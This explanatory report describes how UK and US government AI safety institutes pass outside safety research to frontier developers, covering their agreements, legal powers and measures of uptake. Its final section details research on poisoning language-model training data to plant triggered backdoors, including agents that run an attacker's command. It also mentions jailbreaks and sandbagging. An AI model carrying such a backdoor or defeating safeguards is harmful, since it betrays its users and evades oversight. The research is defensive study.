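# Government AI safety institutes as a channel between outside research and AI developers

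## The institutes, the developers and the agreements between them

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. Britain set up the first in November 2023, and the United States began building its own the same month. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have since created similar bodies, often with British help. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one has had three names in three years, and most writing about it still uses the second, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

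Both institutes have agreements with the companies that build the strongest AI models. Institute staff can work on a model before its public release and tell the company what they find. University researchers who devise better ways to test or protect models usually have no such agreement, so the institutes are one possible route for outside research to reach developers.

### Why outsiders struggle to study frontier models

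Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights. These companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, so everyone else uses those models by sending text and getting text back.

When a model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, it may have been trained to refuse, a separate program may have blocked the request, or the model may lack the chemistry knowledge to help. Refusal training and blocking programs are safeguards, measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Another safeguard is account monitoring, in which the company looks for users who keep making such requests. From outside, a lack of knowledge can look just like a safeguard, so a researcher who wants to know how dangerous the model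 would be if its safeguards failed has to examine it without them. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency that houses CAISI.

Outside researchers can instead study open-weight models, which anyone can download. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. But downloading an open model does not give researchers OpenAI's filters or Anthropic's monitoring, which a new safety method may be meant to improve.

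AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, also make testing harder. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way, and needs the full record of its steps to catch it (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, November 2026).

Red-teaming is attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. For example, a developer might ask a dozen testers to spend a week trying to get a nerve-agent recipe out of a new chatbot. Most tricks that work are narrow, in that one odd phrasing gets one bad answer. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many harmful requests, such as a fixed page of text that gets an answer when a user pastes it in front of a question about nerve agents,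 malware or pipe bombs. This is much worse for the developer because once one person discovers the technique, everyone else can copy it.

Developers describe some of this work in a system card, the report they publish with a model on its abilities, risks and tests. In its card for GPT-4, from March 2023, OpenAI said it had engaged more than 50 outside experts to probe the model. Pre-deployment access is access to a model or its safeguards before the public can use them. The American and British institutes have used it together, and NIST lists a joint pre-deployment test among its publications. Testing at this stage lets a company fix a weakness before members of the public can find and exploit it.

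### The British institute

AISI is a directorate within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government opened it as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. DSIT's annual report for the year to March (DSIT, 2026) named two parts of the department as functionally independent, and AISI was not one of them. AISI's staff work under ministers, who in 2026 were Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister.

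The AI Security Institute describes its technical work as monitoring AI development, evaluating risks to national security and public safety, and "advancing solutions like safeguards, alignment, and control". Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its makers intend, and control means preventing damage from a model that does not. The work on solutions is the obvious starting point for an outsider with a new method, since its staff are looking for things a developer could adopt.

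DSIT reported that by July 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had over 100 technical staff. Some of the senior technical staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute pays less than the private sector, so these recruits presumably took a pay cut.

AISI is well funded for a body of this kind. According to *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion column in Mint, the government gave it £240 million in 2025, presumably to cover several years, and its annual budget is about £66 million. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million (AFP, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), which is a little under two years of the current annual budget. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade body techUK, lists the sum among the measures in that month's Budget.

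### The American institute

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST, and it was meant to draw on a wide range of contributors. In November 2023 NIST held a public workshop to launch the institute and proposed several working groups, including one on society and technology. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, recalls asking there for all the groups to address civil society's concerns. That did not happen, and the society group became a safety and security group. Oduro is a policy manager at the research organisation Data & Society and an interested party, but her account suggests that the institute was not fully open to outsiders even before the government changed.

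President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. On 3 June that year his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, as quoted in Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. The centre stayed within NIST. Its new task was to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research. The old mission, on Oduro's reading, had been to advance the science of AI safety together with academia, civil society and companies. CAISI's task still included working with developers but no longer included academia and civil society, which is probably the change that matters most for research that starts outside the companies.

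The centre took its third name in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and NIST also titled its general page on AI *Super intelligence*. The centre's mandate hardly changed. Its own page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the sentence from NIST (2025) about being industry's point of contact, with "SI" in place of "AI". Its evaluations are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It is also to assess the AI systems of adversary countries, look for backdoors in them, and guard against foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome. The mandate does not mention alignment or control. A researcher with a method for catching a model that hides its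 intentions would find colleagues at AISI whose job covers it, but would have to present it to CAISI as a security matter.

The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he started the job, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, then also became the centre's acting director. The Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks, but Raman was still acting director on 8 November, according to the Associated Press.

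It is also not settled whom the staff answer to. The news website The Information reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross lost his post in November, as Hindustan Times reported in *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry about political influence over findings. Others told the AP that being closer to the president could bring prominence and perhaps money.

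CAISI certainly lacks money. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, the Associated Press reported in November. That ratio fits Mint's figure of £66 million (something over $80 million) for the British institute, and the extra British funding will presumably widen the gap. The Associated Press calls the centre tiny and reports that staff have left. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has publicly urged the government to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities.

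### What the agreements cover

The American agreements came in two rounds. On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, which NIST described in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release. The institute and each company would jointly research how to evaluate abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

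On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to suit the new administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The newer agreements provide for evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and what NIST called "targeted research", and they allow testing in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through a task force on AI and national security, which brings in knowledge of weapons that few outside evaluators could lawfully hold. Within weeks White House officials told CAISI to take the announcement down while the administration completed an executive order on testing frontier models, the Hindustan Times reported.

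In Britain, DSIT said in July 2026 that AISI had secured access agreements with "the major frontier developers", but did not name them. AISI has announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that expands an existing partnership. OpenAI and Anthropic also send AISI unreleased models, although that access lapsed for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House reportedly asked the companies to hold new models back.

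CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and AISI had tested more than 30 models by July. These counts do not show that CAISI, the smaller body, does more, because one model can go through several evaluations and neither count measures the depth of testing.

The provisions on joint research and feedback matter more for getting outside methods to developers than the more publicized access to models. Access lets an institute find a problem, while joint research on "methods to mitigate those risks", in the wording of the 2024 announcement, could bring in a solution developed elsewhere. But nothing in NIST's account of either round of agreements requires a company to act on what an institute tells it, and the 2026 announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements".

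### What the law requires

Neither institute can make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote on 17 November 2026 that AISI has no legal power to compel access and depends on the developers' goodwill. Changing that would take legislation.

In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that told agencies to write a framework for testing frontier models. Under the framework, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out reading the framework as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

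The accord that Trump and several AI companies signed in late September is also voluntary, and its outside check comes from auditors the companies hire. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz, in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies have promised to hire these auditors by the end of 2026 and want an independent committee to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill to make reviews compulsory, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November 2026. A week later it was still in committee. Developers would have to submit covered models for a 30-day review, which the government could extend by another 30 days, and could generally release them only after acting on the recommendations. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, but the models would go to the National Security Agency.

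## What it means to carry a method to a developer

Developers can ignore what an institute tells them, so AISI and CAISI influence AI models only as far as companies find them useful, and usefulness is easy to claim. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* credits AISI's work with strengthening safeguards in real systems, helping companies decide what to release, and giving the public "visible proof" of Britain's commitment to responsible AI. A developer could check the claim about safeguards against its own records, but the claim about visible proof concerns public confidence and could be true even if no developer had changed anything.

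### Intermediaries and their neighbours

An intermediary is a body that brings a method or finding to a developer, whether or not it produced the work itself. Suppose a doctoral student in Leeds finds a better way to spot users who split one dangerous question into twenty harmless ones. If AISI staff take her technique to Anthropic, AISI is an intermediary. It would also be one if its own staff had invented the technique.

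The term "intermediary" comes from research on innovation. Howells (2006), in *Intermediation and the role of intermediaries in innovation*, defined it as any organisation that acts as an "agent or broker" between two or more parties at some point in the development of something new. Taken strictly, that excludes an institute handing over its own invention, because it is not acting between other parties. The book chapter *What Are Innovation Intermediaries?* extends the definition beyond brokerage, which suits the AI institutes better because they do a good deal of research themselves. *The Innovation Intermediary* (Noviaristanti, Acur and Mendibil, 2016) reviews 127 articles on the subject and lists specialised government agencies among the early examples. It also reports that an intermediary may help by lowering search costs. For example, the Leeds student does not know whom to write to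 at OpenAI, whose safety staff cannot read every paper on jailbreaks.

A regulator, unlike an intermediary, can require a change. The Associated Press contrasts the testing of AI models with the work of the US car-safety regulator, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. Three months after it opened, the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that it was "not a regulator", that it did not aim to designate any system "safe", and that release decisions were not its responsibility. The AI Security Institute has also called companies "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models". In October 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, promised stronger protection against AI threats. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers in his plans, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises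 greater safeguards*.

An auditor checks a company against a set of rules and reports to outsiders such as investors or customers. AISI could hardly have done that in 2024, when by its own account the field had "virtually no established standards of best practice". An audit can also succeed without teaching the company anything new, which would be a failure for an intermediary.

A developer chooses what a paid contractor works on and can decline to hire it again, though a security firm hired to attack a chatbot may bring a new technique. Taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI, so the institutes' staff can raise problems that the developer did not ask about. These staff may also know things that a company cannot buy. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified founding AISI by arguing that only governments can run national-security evaluations, which need very sensitive knowledge.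 This argument is convincing for nerve agents but less so for hacking, where private firms have plenty of experts.

An academic who co-writes a paper with a developer's staff has normally finished the job when the paper comes out, but an intermediary still has most of its work to do, because the developer may read about a method, or even help test it, and then not use it.

### Answering to both sides

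Political scientists have studied a similar problem in environmental policy, where scientists and officials need each other but do not entirely trust each other. *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, 2001) starts from the idea of "boundary work", the ways people draw and redraw the line between science and everything else. Blurring the line can lead to better policy, but it can also politicise the science, and a boundary organisation is one remedy for that.

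*Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) gives three criteria for a boundary organization. It lets both sides make and use shared products, involves people from both sides alongside professional mediators, and is separately accountable to each side.

The county offices that advise American farmers come close to meeting all three. A county educator turns research from the state's agricultural college into advice for particular farms. The college employs the educator, and an elected county committee can recommend hiring and firing. On the High Plains, where irrigation was depleting a shared aquifer, educators brought farmers and scientists together to work on models of crops and groundwater. Farmers supplied realistic inputs and scientists supplied the hydrology. Neither group alone could have built a model that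 was both relevant and scientifically sound.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution from vehicles, received about $3 million each from the US environmental regulator and the car industry while the two were disputing the science behind emissions rules. An independent board protected its credibility, but a 1993 National Academy of Sciences review found that its research was good but not relevant or timely enough. Answering to two sides also does not guarantee survival. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, mainly to save money, although both parties respected it.

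AISI meets the criteria only in part. It produces shared products, and some of its senior staff used to work for developers, but it formally answers to ministers. Its own website places it in DSIT, while the government's page for it places it in the Cabinet Office. The government page describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of AI risks, so developers are not the main audience. AISI also says on its own site that it works with researchers, developers and other governments "to affect how AI is developed". Developers have no formal say in how AISI runs, but they can stop sending it models, which probably gives them more influence than a seat on a board would. The Leeds student has no influence over AISI, and nobody to complain to if it never passes on her technique.

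The theory of boundary organisations gives only limited support here. Guston and colleagues called their workshop a "plausibility probe" and did not set out to test whether such organisations help knowledge move between groups. They were also concerned with the boundary between science and politics, whereas the one here is between outside researchers and companies.

Guston and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of shared product applies well to AI safety institutes. A "boundary object" is something each side uses for its own purposes without changing its own practice. For example, a scientist uses a patent to establish priority, and a politician uses it to measure whether research is productive. A "standardized package" changes practice on both sides, as when a model agreement for joint research leads government scientists and firms to cooperate more often. An institute's test report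 can easily be a boundary object, which the developer mentions in a system card and a minister mentions in a speech. A test that the institute and the company both run on every new model would be a standardized package.

### What each kind of work can move

An institute can pass on methods, findings and reassurance. A method is a procedure that someone else can repeat on a different model, such as the Leeds student's way of spotting split questions. A finding is a fact about a particular system, such as that a certain page of text gets a certain chatbot to produce malware. Reassurance gives ministers, customers or the public confidence, and it does not require the developer to change anything.

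Joint research with a developer has the best chance of carrying a method into the company. The developer's staff run the method on their own model, learn where it goes wrong, and stay at the company after the project ends. Research with a third party requires a further step, because the method reaches a developer only when the developer lets somebody use it on its systems. In March 2026, for example, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

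Testing mostly gives developers findings rather than methods. In early work with the firm Faculty AI, AISI broke a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts, and more sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours. A developer learns from this that its safeguards are weak but not how to strengthen them. AISI also decided to keep the details of its testing methods confidential to prevent manipulation. This is sensible, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass them, but it also keeps some methods from companies that might use them.

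Testing can also produce only reassurance, at least in public. In October 2026, Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but gave no results, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Companies that buy AI services may at first have taken AISI's testing as a sign that a model was fit to use, according to Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders*, although whoever deploys the service is still responsible for how it behaves.

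Passing on other people's methods is the function closest to brokerage in Howells's sense. One of AISI's three original functions was to set up channels for sharing information with companies, academics and civil society, among others. At the November 2023 summit where the government launched it, AISI showed work by three outside groups, METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. In Redwood's experiment, a strong model wrote code with deliberate flaws, and a weaker model looked for them and missed them about half the time. AISI said it wanted to show a broad audience the state of the field. To carry Redwood's method to a developer, and not just its result, AISI would have had to help set up the same pair of models around the developer's coding assistant.

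Shared tools have a method built in. Anyone who runs Inspect, AISI's open-source software for evaluations, tests models the way AISI's engineers laid out. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, and say it could become the standard tool across the industry, including among developers. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, carries less of a method. The data company Scale published one for chemistry, DualChem, through a partnership with CAISI (by then CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). DualChem's stated aim is to help government agencies judge a model's risk. A developer could also run it, but would get only a score, with no guidance on how to improve a bad one.

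Funding and convening researchers does not by itself carry a method to a developer. A grant can pay for the Leeds student to develop her technique, but somebody still has to take it to a company. NIST has run a consortium on AI measurement since 2024, and its membership has grown from about 200 to about 280. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST had published no record of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments by the time it relaunched the group in May 2026 with six task groups. Members may have exchanged useful methods, but nobody outside can tell. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should not become a research funder, because it must avoid overstretching its technical staff.

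Written guidance can spread a method widely with little effort, since even developers with no agreement with an institute can read it. It is also the easiest form of help to ignore. NIST lists developing best practices among CAISI's tasks, but no company has to follow them. Guidance conveys more of a method when it is specific. "Test your safeguards regularly" adds nothing to what a developer already knows, so useful guidance would set out details such as how many people should attack a filter, for how many hours, and what result should delay a release.

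### Five degrees of uptake

Uptake is a developer's use of a method or finding from outside. It comes in degrees, and each degree leaves different public evidence.

| Degree | What the developer does | Public evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | Mentions or praises the work | A citation, a thank-you in a system card, a joint announcement |
| Tried | Uses the method at least once on its own models | Results from a named model, with a statement of who ran the test |
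| Changed one system | Alters a particular model or safeguard because of the work | A description of the flaw and the fix, ideally with a retest by outsiders |
| Used routinely | Applies the method to one model after another | The same method, with results, in several successive system cards |
| Written into a published policy or standard | Commits in writing to the method, or follows a standard that contains it | The text itself, naming the method and when the developer must use it |

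Praise from a company, however warm, counts only as acknowledgement. A one-line report that the company retrained a filter gives readers more information about its products than a statement calling an institute's feedback "invaluable."

The degrees of adoption do not always build on one another. A developer may use a method on every model for years and never write it into a policy, because a written commitment would make it awkward to stop. It may also publish a policy and fail to follow it. Written policy is the easiest degree to verify, but it is a poor guide to what the company's engineers routinely do. Repeated results in system cards are better evidence of that.

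Public evidence will also miss some cases where developers adopt a method. Developers have good reason not to describe their filters in detail, because attackers read system cards too. AISI publishes only a selection of its results, and according to the Associated Press, Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. Without a public record, outsiders can't tell whether a developer used or ignored the work. But an institute that cites its influence when asking for public money should expect people to discount influence they cannot see.

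### Whether the developer would have done it anyway

If a developer would have adopted a method without the institute, the institute deserves no credit for the adoption. Applying this counterfactual test can considerably shrink an impressive record of adopted methods.

Suppose an institute reports ten jailbreaks to a company a month before a launch. The company's own testers would have found six of them before the launch, and users would have found three more soon after it. The company can truthfully thank the institute for ten findings, but the report made a difference for only four. It revealed one flaw that nobody else would have caught and let the company fix three others before the public found them. Those four findings are still worth having, especially if one concerned nerve agents.

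Nobody can observe what would have happened without the institute, so the test of whether it made a difference relies on indirect evidence. If developers who had no agreement with any institute adopted the same practice at about the same time, the institute probably made little difference. It probably made a large difference if the practice depends on secret knowledge of weapons. It also matters whether the method was already public, and whether another body, such as a nonprofit, was about to bring it to the company.

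Testimony from the people involved is weaker evidence. Both sides have reasons to exaggerate an institute's help, since institutes have budgets to defend and companies gain goodwill by thanking a government that might one day regulate them. A company also has a reason to understate that help, because acknowledging it means admitting that its own testers missed something. Exaggeration probably outweighs understatement when the thanks are general, but a detailed account of a particular flaw deserves more trust.

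### Three hard cases

Suppose a university group, an institute and a developer publish a paper together on catching models that deliberately do badly in tests. The developer's staff ran the method on one of the company's models, but no product changed afterwards. The institute acted as an intermediary because a method reached the developer, and the degree of uptake is "tried". If the company had contributed only its name and access to a model, the uptake would be "acknowledged". If the method worked badly, the paper might have persuaded the company to drop a plan to rely on it. That would be a real benefit, even though no product changed, but it would count for more than "tried" only if the company described the plan it had dropped.

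Suppose an institute runs the Leeds student's search program on a new chatbot and finds a phrase that unlocks instructions for making explosives. The company blocks the phrase within a week but never runs the program itself, so the method has no uptake unless the company at least mentioned it. Recording only the fix would overstate what happened, because the company's next model may have a different weak phrase that someone at the institute would have to find, but recording only the lack of uptake would leave out that the explosives instructions are gone from a product people use.

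The hardest case is a practice that a developer and an institute reach separately. Suppose the institute publishes guidance in March recommending that outsiders attack a model's filters for at least 200 hours before release, and a developer's system card in April describes such an exercise. Recruiting the attackers and running the exercise takes time, so the developer almost certainly began before the guidance came out and did not get the practice from the published version. It could still have got the practice from the institute if it had seen a draft in the autumn. An unusual detail common to both documents, such as the same odd definition of a successful attack, would be better evidence of a link than the dates. It would not settle who borrowed from whom, because institute staff who once worked for the developer may have brought the practice with them.

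## Joint research on poisoned training data

In October 2025 AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a study of how easily an outsider could corrupt a language model through its training text. It is a useful case of joint research because the paper records who ran which experiments. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to corrupt models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

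Data poisoning means planting text in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. A poisoner might use it to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. For example, a coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound code except when a user's files mention a certain bank. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them.

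### Why researchers thought in percentages

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Anyone can put up a web page, so anyone can try to get text into the next model's pretraining data.

Most earlier work assumed that a poisoner had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, a natural assumption since a few hundred bad pages ought to matter less among a billion good ones than among a million. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment by Yiming Zhang and others, including Rando and Nicholas Carlini, who both also worked on the new study. That team planted several kinds of backdoor by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. But they trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so 0.1% was always the same amount of poison, and the experiment could not show whether the percentage or the amount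 mattered.

Developers train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb, known as "Chinchilla-optimal", is 20 tokens per parameter, where a token is a word or a piece of one. By that rule a model with 13 billion parameters is trained on 260 billion tokens, and a poisoner who needed 0.1% of them would have to plant 260 million. If an attack required a fixed percentage of the training data, the largest models would be fairly safe just because of their size. There was already some reason to doubt that size protected them, because larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text.

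### The 72 models

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places, which made 12 combinations. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, to see whether clean text diluted the poison when model size stayed the same, which added another 12. Because training runs vary, they ran each combination three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

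The backdoor was harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. Anthropic gives two reasons for this choice in its account of the study. Researchers can easily measure whether the backdoor works, and they can do so during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code shows up reliably only after further training for coding.

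The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, the inverse of the average probability (the geometric mean) of each token in a text. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to picking every token at random from 50 equally likely options. The researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts that the models had not seen in training, with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because by that point the text was visibly incoherent.

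### A fixed count against a fixed percentage

No model of any size learned the backdoor reliably from 100 documents. With 250 documents, all of them did, and the rise in perplexity at the end of training was over 200, well above the threshold.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Dividing that by the number of tokens in each model's training text gives the shares in the table. The fourth column shows how many documents a poisoner would need if the share had to stay at the smallest model's 0.0035%, and the last column lists approximate values read from Anthropic's chart.

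| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed at a fixed 0.0035% | Rise in perplexity late in training, with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 | 400 to 500 |

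The two views predict opposite results for the bottom row. If the percentage of poisoned data matters, the number of documents an attacker needs grows in proportion to the training data, and 250 should have no effect on the largest model. The smallest model may have needed fewer than 250, but 100 were not enough. The largest model trained on almost 22 times as much text, so on the percentage view it should have needed at least 2,100 or so, but 250 were enough.

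If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, the attacker needs no more of them as developers draw on more of the web, and has more places to plant them. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow.

"Near-constant" is a fair description, although the four model sizes matched more closely with 500 poisoned documents than with 250. With 500, all four began to produce gibberish at about the same stage of training and ended with rises of roughly 355 to 460. With 250, the smallest model began last and was the least affected. On Anthropic's charts, the two largest models began to produce gibberish after seeing about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after about 150 to 250. If there is a trend with size in these runs, it is that larger models were more vulnerable.

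To check that the result was not limited to backdoors that produce gibberish, the researchers used Pythia, a family of open models from the nonprofit EleutherAI, which publishes snapshots from partway through their training. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on the share. The attack also took about the same number of poisoned examples whether the model was a quarter of the way through its original training or almost at the end. The poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on standard benchmarks, so benchmark scores alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

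### Fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, to make it helpful and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. This data can be poisoned too, for instance by a contractor who writes some of the examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Whether the backdoor worked again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

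The researchers found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The German-switching backdoor passed an 80% success rate at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest.

They also fitted a formula to these results. For a set of *n* examples of which *β* are poisoned, the success rate *s* is roughly

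$$s = (2/n)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Solving for the number of poisoned examples gives

$$\beta = \frac{\ln\ln(n/2) - \ln\ln(1/s)}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

The formula depends on the size of the training set only through a logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. Increasing the set from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds about five to the number of poisoned examples needed, whatever the target success rate. The formula is less accurate on absolute numbers. It predicts an 80% success rate with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, fewer than the runs needed. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same data.

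### Whether clean training removes the backdoor

Further training on clean text weakened the backdoors at varying rates. In the Pythia model, at least 1,700 more steps of clean pretraining slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor. The speed depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but the researchers had only three cases to compare and drew no rule from them. In the Llama model, poison followed by 100,000 clean examples had almost no effect by the end.

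The researchers also tried a stand-in for safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer in English even when the question was in German. This cut the attack's success rate to almost zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples cut it to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. These results are good for defenders, but the test was favourable because the researchers knew that the hidden behaviour was a switch to German and could write corrective examples to match. A developer would not normally know what a poisoner had planted. The researchers say they did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training.

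### How far the result reaches

The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and frontier models are much larger. The behaviours were also simple and low-stakes. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant a backdoor that defeats a model's refusals or corrupts the code it writes than one that produces gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside paper, likewise accepts that the study makes poisoning more plausible, but not that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

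The researchers also put the poisoned documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's filters. Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks of the Turing Institute, who co-wrote the study, wrote that it would be relatively easy to create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles, The Independent reported. The researchers did not test whether such articles would stay on Wikipedia or be selected for a developer's training data.

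Anthropic used this point to defend publication. It argued that attackers were limited mainly by the difficulty of getting any particular document into the data, not by how many documents they could write, and that somebody who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. Anthropic also argued that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the poisoner has to act first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Souly and colleagues released no code or data.

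Both arguments are reasonable. But if the first is right and the number of documents was never the main obstacle, learning that the number is small changes the practical danger less than the headline suggests. The finding does undercut the belief that a very large dataset protects a developer, and Anthropic could no longer hold that belief about its own models.

### What later work found

The most direct follow-up came a year later, with Carlini and Rando again among the co-authors. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an AI agent run an attacker's command on a user's computer, a much more serious behaviour than producing gibberish. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then put each model through full clean training as an agent,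 including safety training.

The backdoor survived, and its effect grew with model size. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. Without the trigger, the models almost never issued it. All three had trained on the same amount of poisoned data, so the larger models were more vulnerable to a given amount, as the earlier study suggested.

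The dose was far larger, though, equivalent to around half a million short documents by the paper's conversion. When Hu and colleagues planted only 250, the success rate after the full training was zero at every model size they tried. With 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter model still issued the command on 1.4% of requests that contained the other trigger, and on none without it.

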